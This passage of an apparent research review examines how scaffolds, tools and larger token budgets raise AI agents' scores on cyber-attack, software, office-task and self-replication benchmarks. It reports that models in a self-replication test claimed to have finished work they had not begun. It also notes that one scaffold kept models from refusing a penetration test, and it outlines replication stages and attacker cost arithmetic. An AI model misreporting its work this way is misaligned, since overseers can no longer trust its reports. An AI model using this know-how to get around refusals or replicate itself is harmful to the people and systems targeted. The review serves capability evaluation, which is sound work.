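Deng and colleagues argue that much of the value of older scaffolds has disappeared. They ran five of them on the web puzzles. Depending on the scaffold, success rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o, released in 2024, and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds therefore fell from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues say it fell by about half, which is true of the relative difference. When they ran four of the scaffolds again on GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, success rates ranged from 50% to 61%, a gap of 11 points, only one point less than with GPT-4o.

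Their explanation for why scaffolds become less useful over time is still plausible. Many older designs made up for weaknesses that newer models mostly don't have, such as a short memory, poor instruction-following or ignorance of common security tools. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a simple scaffold for penetration testing, reports that researchers replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. Smaller models still benefit from the extra structure.

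By contrast, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that different scaffolds gave similarly low scores with weak models, but that the choice of scaffold mattered a great deal with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. With those two models, general coding assistants clearly beat scaffolds designed for capture-the-flag contests.

These findings are compatible if a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a good scaffold, and later no longer needs some of what the scaffold provides. A new scaffold can then exploit the stronger model's abilities. On GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 was 24 points ahead of the best older scaffold. The older scaffolds ran with default settings, however, so careful tuning might have closed some of that gap.

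The gain also depends on the model's starting score. GLM-5.2 already solved 87.5% of the one-day tasks with OpenCode, so no scaffold could have added more than 12.5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the much larger zero-day gain to better searching for the flaw, but the high starting score on the one-day tasks must explain some of the difference.

Mythos Preview shows the same effect on the browser flaws. Coaching helped the model reach the middle tier on only two more flaws, because it already reached that tier on 35 of 41. One tier higher, where it had more room to improve, coaching raised the count from 21 to 27. At the top tier the count fell from 18 to 16, a change small enough to be chance.

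On a third benchmark, ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues solved 79 tasks with GLM-5.2, against 39 in published results for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With the stronger GLM-5.3, they solved 157 against 130. The published runs covered all 869 tasks, while the team chose which tasks to attempt and ran only 225 with the first model and 485 with the second. Their choice cannot have created the lead in the number solved, because Claude Code attempted those tasks too. But the smaller lead with GLM-5.3 doesn't show that the gain is shrinking, because nobody knows how many of the remaining tasks the new scaffold would have solved with either model. The time limits also differed, at eight hours against six.

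Researchers have continued to find large gains in cyber by building a new scaffold for a newer model and testing it on harder tasks. The evidence therefore does not show that scaffold gains in cyber are disappearing, although particular scaffolds become obsolete and particular tests become too easy to measure further gains.

### Tools or orchestration

Task length is the main factor in how much of the gain comes from tools and how much from orchestration (the planning, memory and division of work around the model). The clearest evidence is the step-by-step build of PentestGPT v2.

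| Part added | Web puzzles | 13 practice machines | Network of 5 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer accounted for 14 of the 31 points gained on the web puzzles, which usually take one to three steps, but for none of the gain on the network, where an attack takes five to ten. These shares might have been different if Deng and colleagues had added the parts in another order, and each machine on the network is a large fraction of the total. Their reading of 200 failed runs by the older scaffolds supports this pattern. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning or lost information, which caused most of the failures on longer tasks.

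The starting agent already had a command line and could run security programs from it, so even the 14 points are not purely due to access. The tool layer mostly added reliability and know-how by catching badly formed commands, putting results into a standard format and supplying documentation.

Some of the gain from switching scaffolds came from removing limits that an earlier designer had imposed. The contest-specific scaffolds that did badly with strong Claude models offered a fixed set of tools or unfamiliar substitutes for ordinary commands, while the general assistants let the model work directly in a terminal and install whatever it needed.

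Knowing about more tools does not replace planning either. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) tests a scaffold in which a conventional planning program, rather than the language model, keeps track of the attack. For comparison, it also tests Claude Code with a searchable library describing more than 14,000 attack and scanning modules. Over 20 tasks with three runs each, the library could make the agent more efficient, but the planner improved efficiency and consistency more.

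Wang and colleagues removed the parts of their scaffold one at a time, using GLM-5.3 on 40 ExploitGym tasks. The full scaffold solved 30 tasks. It solved 18 without parallel work, 24 without the division into stages, 24 without the expert notes, and 28 without the shared memory. The version without parallel work used 72% more tokens, so extra computing does not explain the gain from parallel work. The 40 tasks suited the scaffold, which solved 75% of them, compared with 32% of the 485 it attempted with the same model. The expert notes are also outside knowledge, which Wei and colleagues had ruled out. They are easy to copy once a specialist has written them, but an unskilled attacker could not have produced them.

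Some of the measured gain may reflect willingness more than ability. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a real network in which models refused the task when run in Claude Code and another scaffold, but the same models did not refuse when run in a scaffold called ARTEMIS. Avoiding refusals is as useful to an attacker as a gain in skill. Testers may therefore see a low score with one scaffold only because the model declined to try.

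AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cautions that the scaffold's contribution cannot be precisely separated from the model's, and the same holds for tools and orchestration. As a rough estimate, tools and the knowledge of how to use them account for half the gain on short tasks and little of it on long ones. Current models usually come with a command line, so most further gains should come from orchestration and expert knowledge. GLM-5.2's results fit this expectation. OpenCode already gave the model a full set of general tools, yet the team of OpenCode agents scored 10 points higher on Cybench and 32.5 points higher on the zero-day tasks.

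## Software and autonomy experiments that change the scaffold

Results from experiments that change only the scaffold vary more in software and other autonomous work than in cyber. Some experiments raised a model's score from near zero to a high level, while others found no reliable gain. Much of this variation comes from the quality of the weaker scaffold in each comparison. Gains were large when that scaffold lacked something the model needed, such as instructions for its tools or a record of its own reasoning, and small when the scaffold was already adequate.

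### Experiments that found large gains

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair real bugs in open-source software, using each project's own tests to check the repair. AISI tracked the strongest model in a minimal scaffold and the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built. The minimal scaffold was a ReAct agent, which takes an action, reads the result and repeats. The gap between the two was widest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even a new, stronger model in the minimal scaffold did not catch up with the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed.

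AISI does not say whether the 40% gain is relative or in percentage points. The comparison may also overstate how good the outside scaffolds are, because the best of many entries scores well partly by luck, and their designers could tune them on the benchmark's public tasks.

A later experiment on office work produced a larger effect just by giving the models instructions. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. They ran six models in a general scaffold called OpenClaw, first without guidance and then with both documentation of each service's commands, which the agent could open when needed, and a prompt with ten rules based on failures in a pilot. One rule was to process every item, not just the first few. The table gives success rates on the 20 ordinary tasks, with five attempts at each.

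| Model | Without guidance | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% |

The guidance added 39 to 63 points, while the top five models scored within 10 points of one another, with no significant difference between any two. The rate of harmful actions on 24 further safety tasks also rose, from 0–4% to 7–23%, because agents that could now use the services could also misuse them.

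Li and colleagues refined the guidance on the same tasks they used to measure the gain, so they treat the gain as an upper bound for new tasks. The estimates are also rough because there were only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus runs from 42% to 82%. The starting scores are a weak measure of the models' skill because agents without guidance invented commands that did not exist, and between 39% and 65% of their runs ended within three steps. Li and colleagues call this an "information floor".

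ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for one model in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold discards the model's earlier reasoning, except for notes the model chooses to keep. The other, an adapter for the developer's own models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

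| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the standard scaffold but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

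A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100% with an adapter.

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's best scores measures what a tester with only the standard scaffold would have missed. It is not strictly a post-release gain, because ARC Prize published both results on the day the model was released.

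NVIDIA (2026) reports a larger rise on the same benchmark, from 30% to 100% for Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA's agent, AVO, has a lasting memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. But AVO scored 100% on the public games, which engineers can study in advance, while ARC Prize tested Astra on games that it does not publish openly.

### METR's two comparisons

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much a model might improve after testing, to help testers decide how large a safety margin to allow. Its agents attempted 195 tasks from 12 families. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents. The agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their success rate had levelled off by that limit.

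Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) using a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. The June 2023 version solved 30% (±6) with the same scaffold. METR then adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model generate eight possible actions at every step and used a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to pick one. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38% (±6), but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

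The scaffold may still have had an effect. Eight points is close to the nearly 10 that AISI gained from two weeks of work on its cyber scaffold, and 195 tasks are too few to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. The contrast with OpenAI's 25 points is also partly due to METR's study design. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and chose some task families because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on them at least once.

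Other limitations suggest that scaffolds could produce a larger gain. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it left out many obvious techniques. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI might have trained for less. Question answering and reasoning tasks, which leave little for a scaffold to organise, made up 61% of the total weight.

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex produce longer time horizons than its own scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, with 8 million tokens per task. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in a scaffold called Triframe, with 16 million tokens per task. Before each action, Triframe prompts one copy of the model to give advice, several to propose actions and several to rate the proposals.

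METR then drew many random resamples from the results and recalculated the time horizons for each. Claude Code was ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is close to chance. Codex was ahead of METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

METR checked some ways the test could have been unfair. It corrected scores where the marking program had rejected a right answer because of a stray space or line break. It also gave Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. But its versions of the two products were still rough, and METR thinks small changes, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, could bring a moderate improvement.

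METR also used the general GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for Codex. It doubts that the specialised model would have more than doubled the time horizon. But on METR's curve with k = 0.5, even a doubling would raise success on a task as long as the old horizon from 50% to 62%, a bigger gain than AISI's in cyber.

A METR evaluation of the specialised model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that the Codex scaffold can even reduce performance. METR's own scaffold gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with up to 32 million tokens per task, while Codex gave less than an hour. A simple scaffold with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own. The tasks were not identical, so the ratio of nearly three is only a rough estimate. But it shows that the choice of scaffold can matter even when a plain scaffold beats a commercial one.

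### Comparisons that repeat the same run

Most scaffold comparisons run each set-up only once, although scores vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by repeating runs with nothing changed. It tested seven models on a checked version of SWE-bench in three scaffolds. These were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and never shortens its history.

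No scaffold was consistently best. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, as did repeating a run with the same scaffold. On more than 400 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

The choice of scaffold did matter for some models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, and it did not continue that model's answers when they reached a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

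In two other comparisons on software tasks, the scaffold's average effect was also small. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds with the same model, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. For a pass-or-fail score, that 0.3% means a scaffold's average was typically within about 3 points of the overall mean.

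### Testing the explanations

Li and colleagues also ran some ClawsBench models in their developers' own scaffolds, which allows a test of whether the large gains come from supplying missing information. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 solved 30% of tasks in Codex and 1% in OpenClaw, a gap they attribute to Codex's built-in tool definitions. With guidance, the gap between a developer's scaffold and OpenClaw was at most 6 points in the pairs they compared. The scaffold therefore mattered far more when the model did not know how to use the services.

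The models may have been missing fairly little information. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either the documentation or the ten rules alone raised success to about 55–60%, and having both added little. On ARC-AGI-3, the model was missing its own earlier reasoning. By contrast, METR's ReAct loop and mini-SWE-agent already gave models the information they needed for software work, so more elaborate scaffolds mostly reorganised that information.

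Reorganising work can still help on larger projects. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added parts to mini-SWE-agent and tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole software project. Adding all the parts raised scores by 7.4 points with one strong model and 6.2 with another. The most reliable improvements came from structured tools and from helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the program's behaviour with the original's. Adding general-purpose helpers or compressing the history could make results worse.

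These gains are smaller than many in cyber, where the team of agents built by Wang and colleagues added 32.5 points on tasks that required finding a flaw. That scaffold also supplied expert notes, so the information in them may account for some of the difference.

Some large gaps also reflect a baseline scaffold that was poorly connected to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, found that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. In METR's 2024 test, the publicly available scaffolds AutoGPT and a LangChain agent did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. A tester who started from either could have reported a large gain just by switching to a simple loop.

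Network access can also distort a comparison. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because the agent had downloaded the published fix in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. A scaffold with web access would have scored far higher in such a test without making the agent any better at programming.

METR recorded failures that suggest why commercial tools might underperform when no human is present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In one task that limited queries, it wasted most of them on a script that never printed the results. These failures could hide a moderate gain from the tools, but they do not explain why Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored almost the same in Liu and Han's tests, even though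 only Claude Code is a product for human users.

The remaining explanation is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds once made them do. AISI notes that reasoning models can keep track of context and break down problems on their own. Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

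The convergence on SWE-bench is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores from different scaffolds that range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank by more than two-thirds in percentage points. But the best scaffold failed on 20% fewer tasks than the worst with GPT-4o, and 16% fewer with Opus. This comparison is rough because the Opus figures mix two models, but much of the apparent convergence could arise because high scores leave less room for improvement. AISI also does not rule out a test that has become too easy, or a delay before developers build scaffolds that suit newer models.

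### AI research and self-replication

Most of this evidence comes from repairing software, which is only one part of automating AI research. METR's time-horizon tests include small AI research projects, but its scaffold comparison gives one horizon for all tasks combined. In its 2024 comparison, a single machine-learning experiment made up 1% of the weight.

In CORE-Bench, which is closer to research, an agent receives the code behind a published paper, installs the dependencies, runs the code and answers questions about the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, with a general-purpose scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested newer models on a corrected version of the tasks.

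| Model | CORE-Agent | Other scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 24.4% | 37.8% (general) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 35.6% (general) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | About 44 points higher (Codex) |

The scaffold made for the task was better for some models and worse for others. The Opus 4.6 runs used different reasoning settings and their intervals overlap, so the gap between them may not be due to the scaffold. The 44-point gap, however, is far larger than the usual differences in software repair. A tester who ran GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have greatly underestimated the model, even though Opus 4.6 got a perfect score with the same scaffold.

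NVIDIA also used AVO for a real AI engineering task, speeding up the low-level programs that run on its chips. The agent explored more than 500 approaches and saved 40 versions of its program. The best version was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading program for a central operation in language models. This shows that such an agent can do useful research work, but we can't tell how much the scaffold added because NVIDIA's post gives no result for the same model in a simpler scaffold.

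The published self-replication scores compare models, not scaffolds. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the task into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In AISI's first results, the best model had a pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten attempts) above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants counted. A model can reach that level by succeeding on about 7% of independent attempts, so the scores do not imply reliability.

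AISI later reported that, by summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on 11 of the 20 evaluations, up from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. The leading models were still weak at installing copies and keeping access.

A better scaffold might fix some of the failures AISI describes. Models stopped early, claimed to have finished work they had not begun, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was a simulation. Failures on the identity check were due more to a missing tool, and AISI expected those scores to rise as image generators improved.

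The tests measure each ability separately, so they could miss a scaffold's effect on the whole chain. If the four stages were independent, raising the success rate at each from 60% to 70% would raise the chance of completing all four from 13% to 24%. No published experiment in this group directly measures the gain across the whole chain.

### The dispute over unused gains

Some researchers believe that better scaffolds could draw much more ability out of current models. They argue that people discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release, and that developers now move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one thoroughly. They expect the largest gains in messy work, such as running a business, because engineers have spent far more time on coding agents than on agents for other jobs. Floridi (2026) notes in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*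 that different scaffold settings can change one model's reported score several-fold. Despite its own small result, METR wrote in 2024, "We expect substantial headroom to remain."

Sceptics reply that models now fail mostly because they lack understanding, for example when fixing a difficult fault in unfamiliar code, and that no scaffold supplies that understanding. They also argue that developers' training has already brought out the abilities that were easy to reach. On this view, a model's performance on the tasks it trained on is a rough upper limit for what a better scaffold could achieve on messier ones. METR's 2024 result partly supports them, because METR gained much less from working on the scaffold than OpenAI had from training.

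A better scaffold may not exist yet, so comparing existing ones cannot show how much a model could gain. A more direct test keeps the model fixed while its scaffold develops. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, did this with 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. Token use nearly doubled, but the score did not rise significantly. This is good evidence against steady gains from routine product updates, though a team trying to maximise one dangerous ability would work differently.

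The sceptics have the better argument on ordinary software repair, where current models do about as well with a command line as with a commercial product. Their upper limit is less convincing for unfamiliar work, because it assumes that training on code reveals the most a model could do in other fields. A model may have knowledge of those fields that coding tasks don't require. ClawsBench and CORE-Bench show that gains of 40 points or more are still possible when the scaffold suits the task badly. Anyone can obtain such a gain by supplying the missing instructions or changing the scaffold, but usually only once.

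## Experiments that raise the computing budget of a fixed model

Raising a model's token budget costs money but requires no new scaffold and little expertise. Testers can do it in much the same way in any domain, so these experiments come closest to comparing domains by a single method. The gains were large in cyber and mathematics but almost zero on health questions. In software, the gain depends largely on how small the starting budget was.

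### How AISI varied the budget

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, published the technical paper on the institute's main study in June 2026. AISI published further results in July in a post titled *More compute, more capability*. The time-horizon figures come only from that post, which lists a second technical paper as forthcoming.

The study ran three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on five public benchmarks, all with the same simple ReAct scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those runs, but not the other five, it was told after each submission whether its answer was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it kept repeating the same one. McFadyen and colleagues added cyber data that AISI had collected earlier in a similar way. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens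 per run, and five had attempted a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

The researchers noted how many tokens each long run had used when it first reached its best score, rather than repeating the runs at each budget. A run that succeeded after 6 million tokens therefore counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) warns that this method gives the same results as separate runs only if the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller budget. An agent told it had 1 million tokens might have taken a quicker route. In that case, the study understates results at small budgets and overstates the gain from larger ones. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

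The scoring is also generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the health questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Results in each field

According to AISI's July post, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions (the academic questions were capped at 5 million). The post does not specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, but results in the technical paper suggest they are relative. Average success on the mathematics benchmark rose 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, to 62.5%, a relative gain of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, success on software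 tasks rose roughly 13 points, from about 53% to 66%.

The technical paper starts instead from the largest budget that published evaluations of each benchmark typically allow. The last column of the table shows what each gain would be for a tenfold increase in budget, assuming every doubling adds the same number of points.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
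|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A tester who already allows 7 or 16 million tokens would therefore already see most of the 25% gain in software. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curve is almost flat at that point. Most failed runs there ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and few ran out of tokens. In METR's scaffold comparison, giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million also barely changed its time horizon. On TerminalBench, by contrast, the gain looks small only because the budget rose by little more than a third,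 and all six models were still improving at the limit.

The mathematics result is based on 12 problems and is imprecise, with a margin of ±11 points. Some of the problems may also have been in the newer models' training data. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it was not. The lower figure is more realistic, because someone with a hard academic question rarely has a reliable way to check the answer.

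On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. But the available tools also differed, since models could run code in the mathematics, software and command-line tasks but had no tools for the health and academic questions. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the model marking the answers may have failed to recognise better ones.

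Neither the paper nor the post tests biological risk or persuasion. HealthBench is the closest of their tests to biology, but it covers clinical reasoning, not dangerous experiments. In fine-tuning experiments on open-weight models, voting over repeated answers did not help with biology questions, which fits the flat curve on HealthBench. But a model that can search the literature or run analysis software has more ways to use a large budget, so the HealthBench result is only weak evidence that extra computing would help little in biology.

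The evidence on AI research is mixed. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents had to improve another model through further training. A version that drew on past experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the basic agent. The extra tokens came with clear gains on easier mathematics and programming tests. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest, about 14 million extra tokens came with only one more solved problem, which could be chance. The agent had spent them refining its original strategy when it needed a different one. The two versions differed in more than their budgets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra computing.

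### One long run or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows either one 10-million-token run, in which an agent has time to repair its mistakes, or ten separate runs of 1 million tokens each.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the full budget into ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Each run needs enough tokens to make progress, and that amount varies by task. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

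HealthBench scores appeared to gain the most from short runs, rising from 50% to 78%, but the 78% is probably too high. The model that marked the answers often disagreed with two stronger models, with errors of about 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of ten runs favours answers that the marker scored too highly. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that reasoning applies to an average of the runs rather than the best one.

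Newer models gained less from short runs, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. With these models, a user who can spend more on a difficult task will often get the best result by letting a single run continue.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

A task that takes a person longer usually takes an agent more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any tested agent had needed to succeed, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

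tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the time a task takes a human multiplies the tokens an agent needs by between 1.6 and 2. Under a fixed token cap, agents can still make a full attempt at short tasks but are cut off early on long ones, and the score doesn't show whether an agent ran out of tokens or lacked the ability. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

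AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week of work billions. That is about a millionfold rise from a minute to a week, much steeper than AISI's own power law implies. A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, so even with b = 1 token use would rise only 2,400-fold. The rule also overstates how many tokens the strongest models need. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt, although each takes an expert at least eight hours.

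AISI had found earlier signs of the problem in work with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones from the larger budgets.

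In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost $10 on average and at most $60. At the average rate, a 1.25-billion-token run would cost about $250. An attacker expecting a large ransom could easily afford that, but it would be expensive for a tester who must run dozens of tasks several times each.

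As the budget per run grew, the average cost of each success first fell and then rose, because in many of the longest runs the agent had already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can start again would do better to abandon such runs.

### Time horizons at different budgets

A cap also lowers the measured time horizon because it removes the longest tasks first. AISI calculated 80% time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks at two budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The estimate for the best current models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

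The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI had said earlier that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million cap. Its July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task, but the answer depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose. The sixfold rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more reliable, because both values are well within the range of task lengths.

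The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder, an AI news site that covered the study, gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. AISI's earlier estimate was 4.7 months, or about 143 days, which also used the smaller budget but covered models since late 2024. The drop from 143 days to between 67 and 91 therefore comes mostly from faster progress among recent models, and only the further drop to between 40 and 50 comes from the larger budget.

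Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems now use more computing. They take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they spend more relative to the human cost of a given task. AISI's figures reflect both. The token limit rose twentyfold and the frontier horizon sevenfold, so the token limit per hour of human work roughly tripled. A run still costs far less, at around $10, than 14 hours of an expert's time.

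METR describes a measure that doesn't require choosing a token limit. An agent and a human get the same amount of money, and the measure is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the human. Agents tend to lead on small budgets and humans on large ones, so there is usually a crossing point. The measure fails when the agent leads at every budget, which could soon be common in cyber.

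### Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges: The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Progress rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

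Replacing the model made a larger difference over the same period. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of the corporate attack on average and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. If the 59% gain is relative and applies to Opus 4.6, ten times the tokens would have taken it to about 15.6 steps. The tenfold budget would then have added about 6 steps, against 8 from eighteen months of new models. The best single run reached step 22, which covers about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. (Its July post puts the total at roughly 20 hours.)

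A large budget helped much less on the industrial range, because extra tokens do little for a model that cannot do the next step at all. Even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none got past step 3.

The paper found no plateau on the ranges, but McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models' runs on The Last Ones and found that two plateaued, Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one. Later models and checkpoints have completed both ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, also solved a harder range in every completed run. That range has stronger security controls and no planted route in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

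Neither of the ranges in the scaling paper has active defenders, so the gain from a larger budget may not carry over to a company that watches its network. An agent that uses 100 million tokens on a live target takes many more actions that defenders could notice, and if they block it early, the rest of the budget is useless. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include active defenders. This limit does not apply to work an attacker can do offline, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws, because defenders cannot see it.

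### Newer models and larger budgets

Newer models generally gained more from a large budget, most clearly on the capture-the-flag tasks. They used fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already do, but McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement at large budgets to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently.

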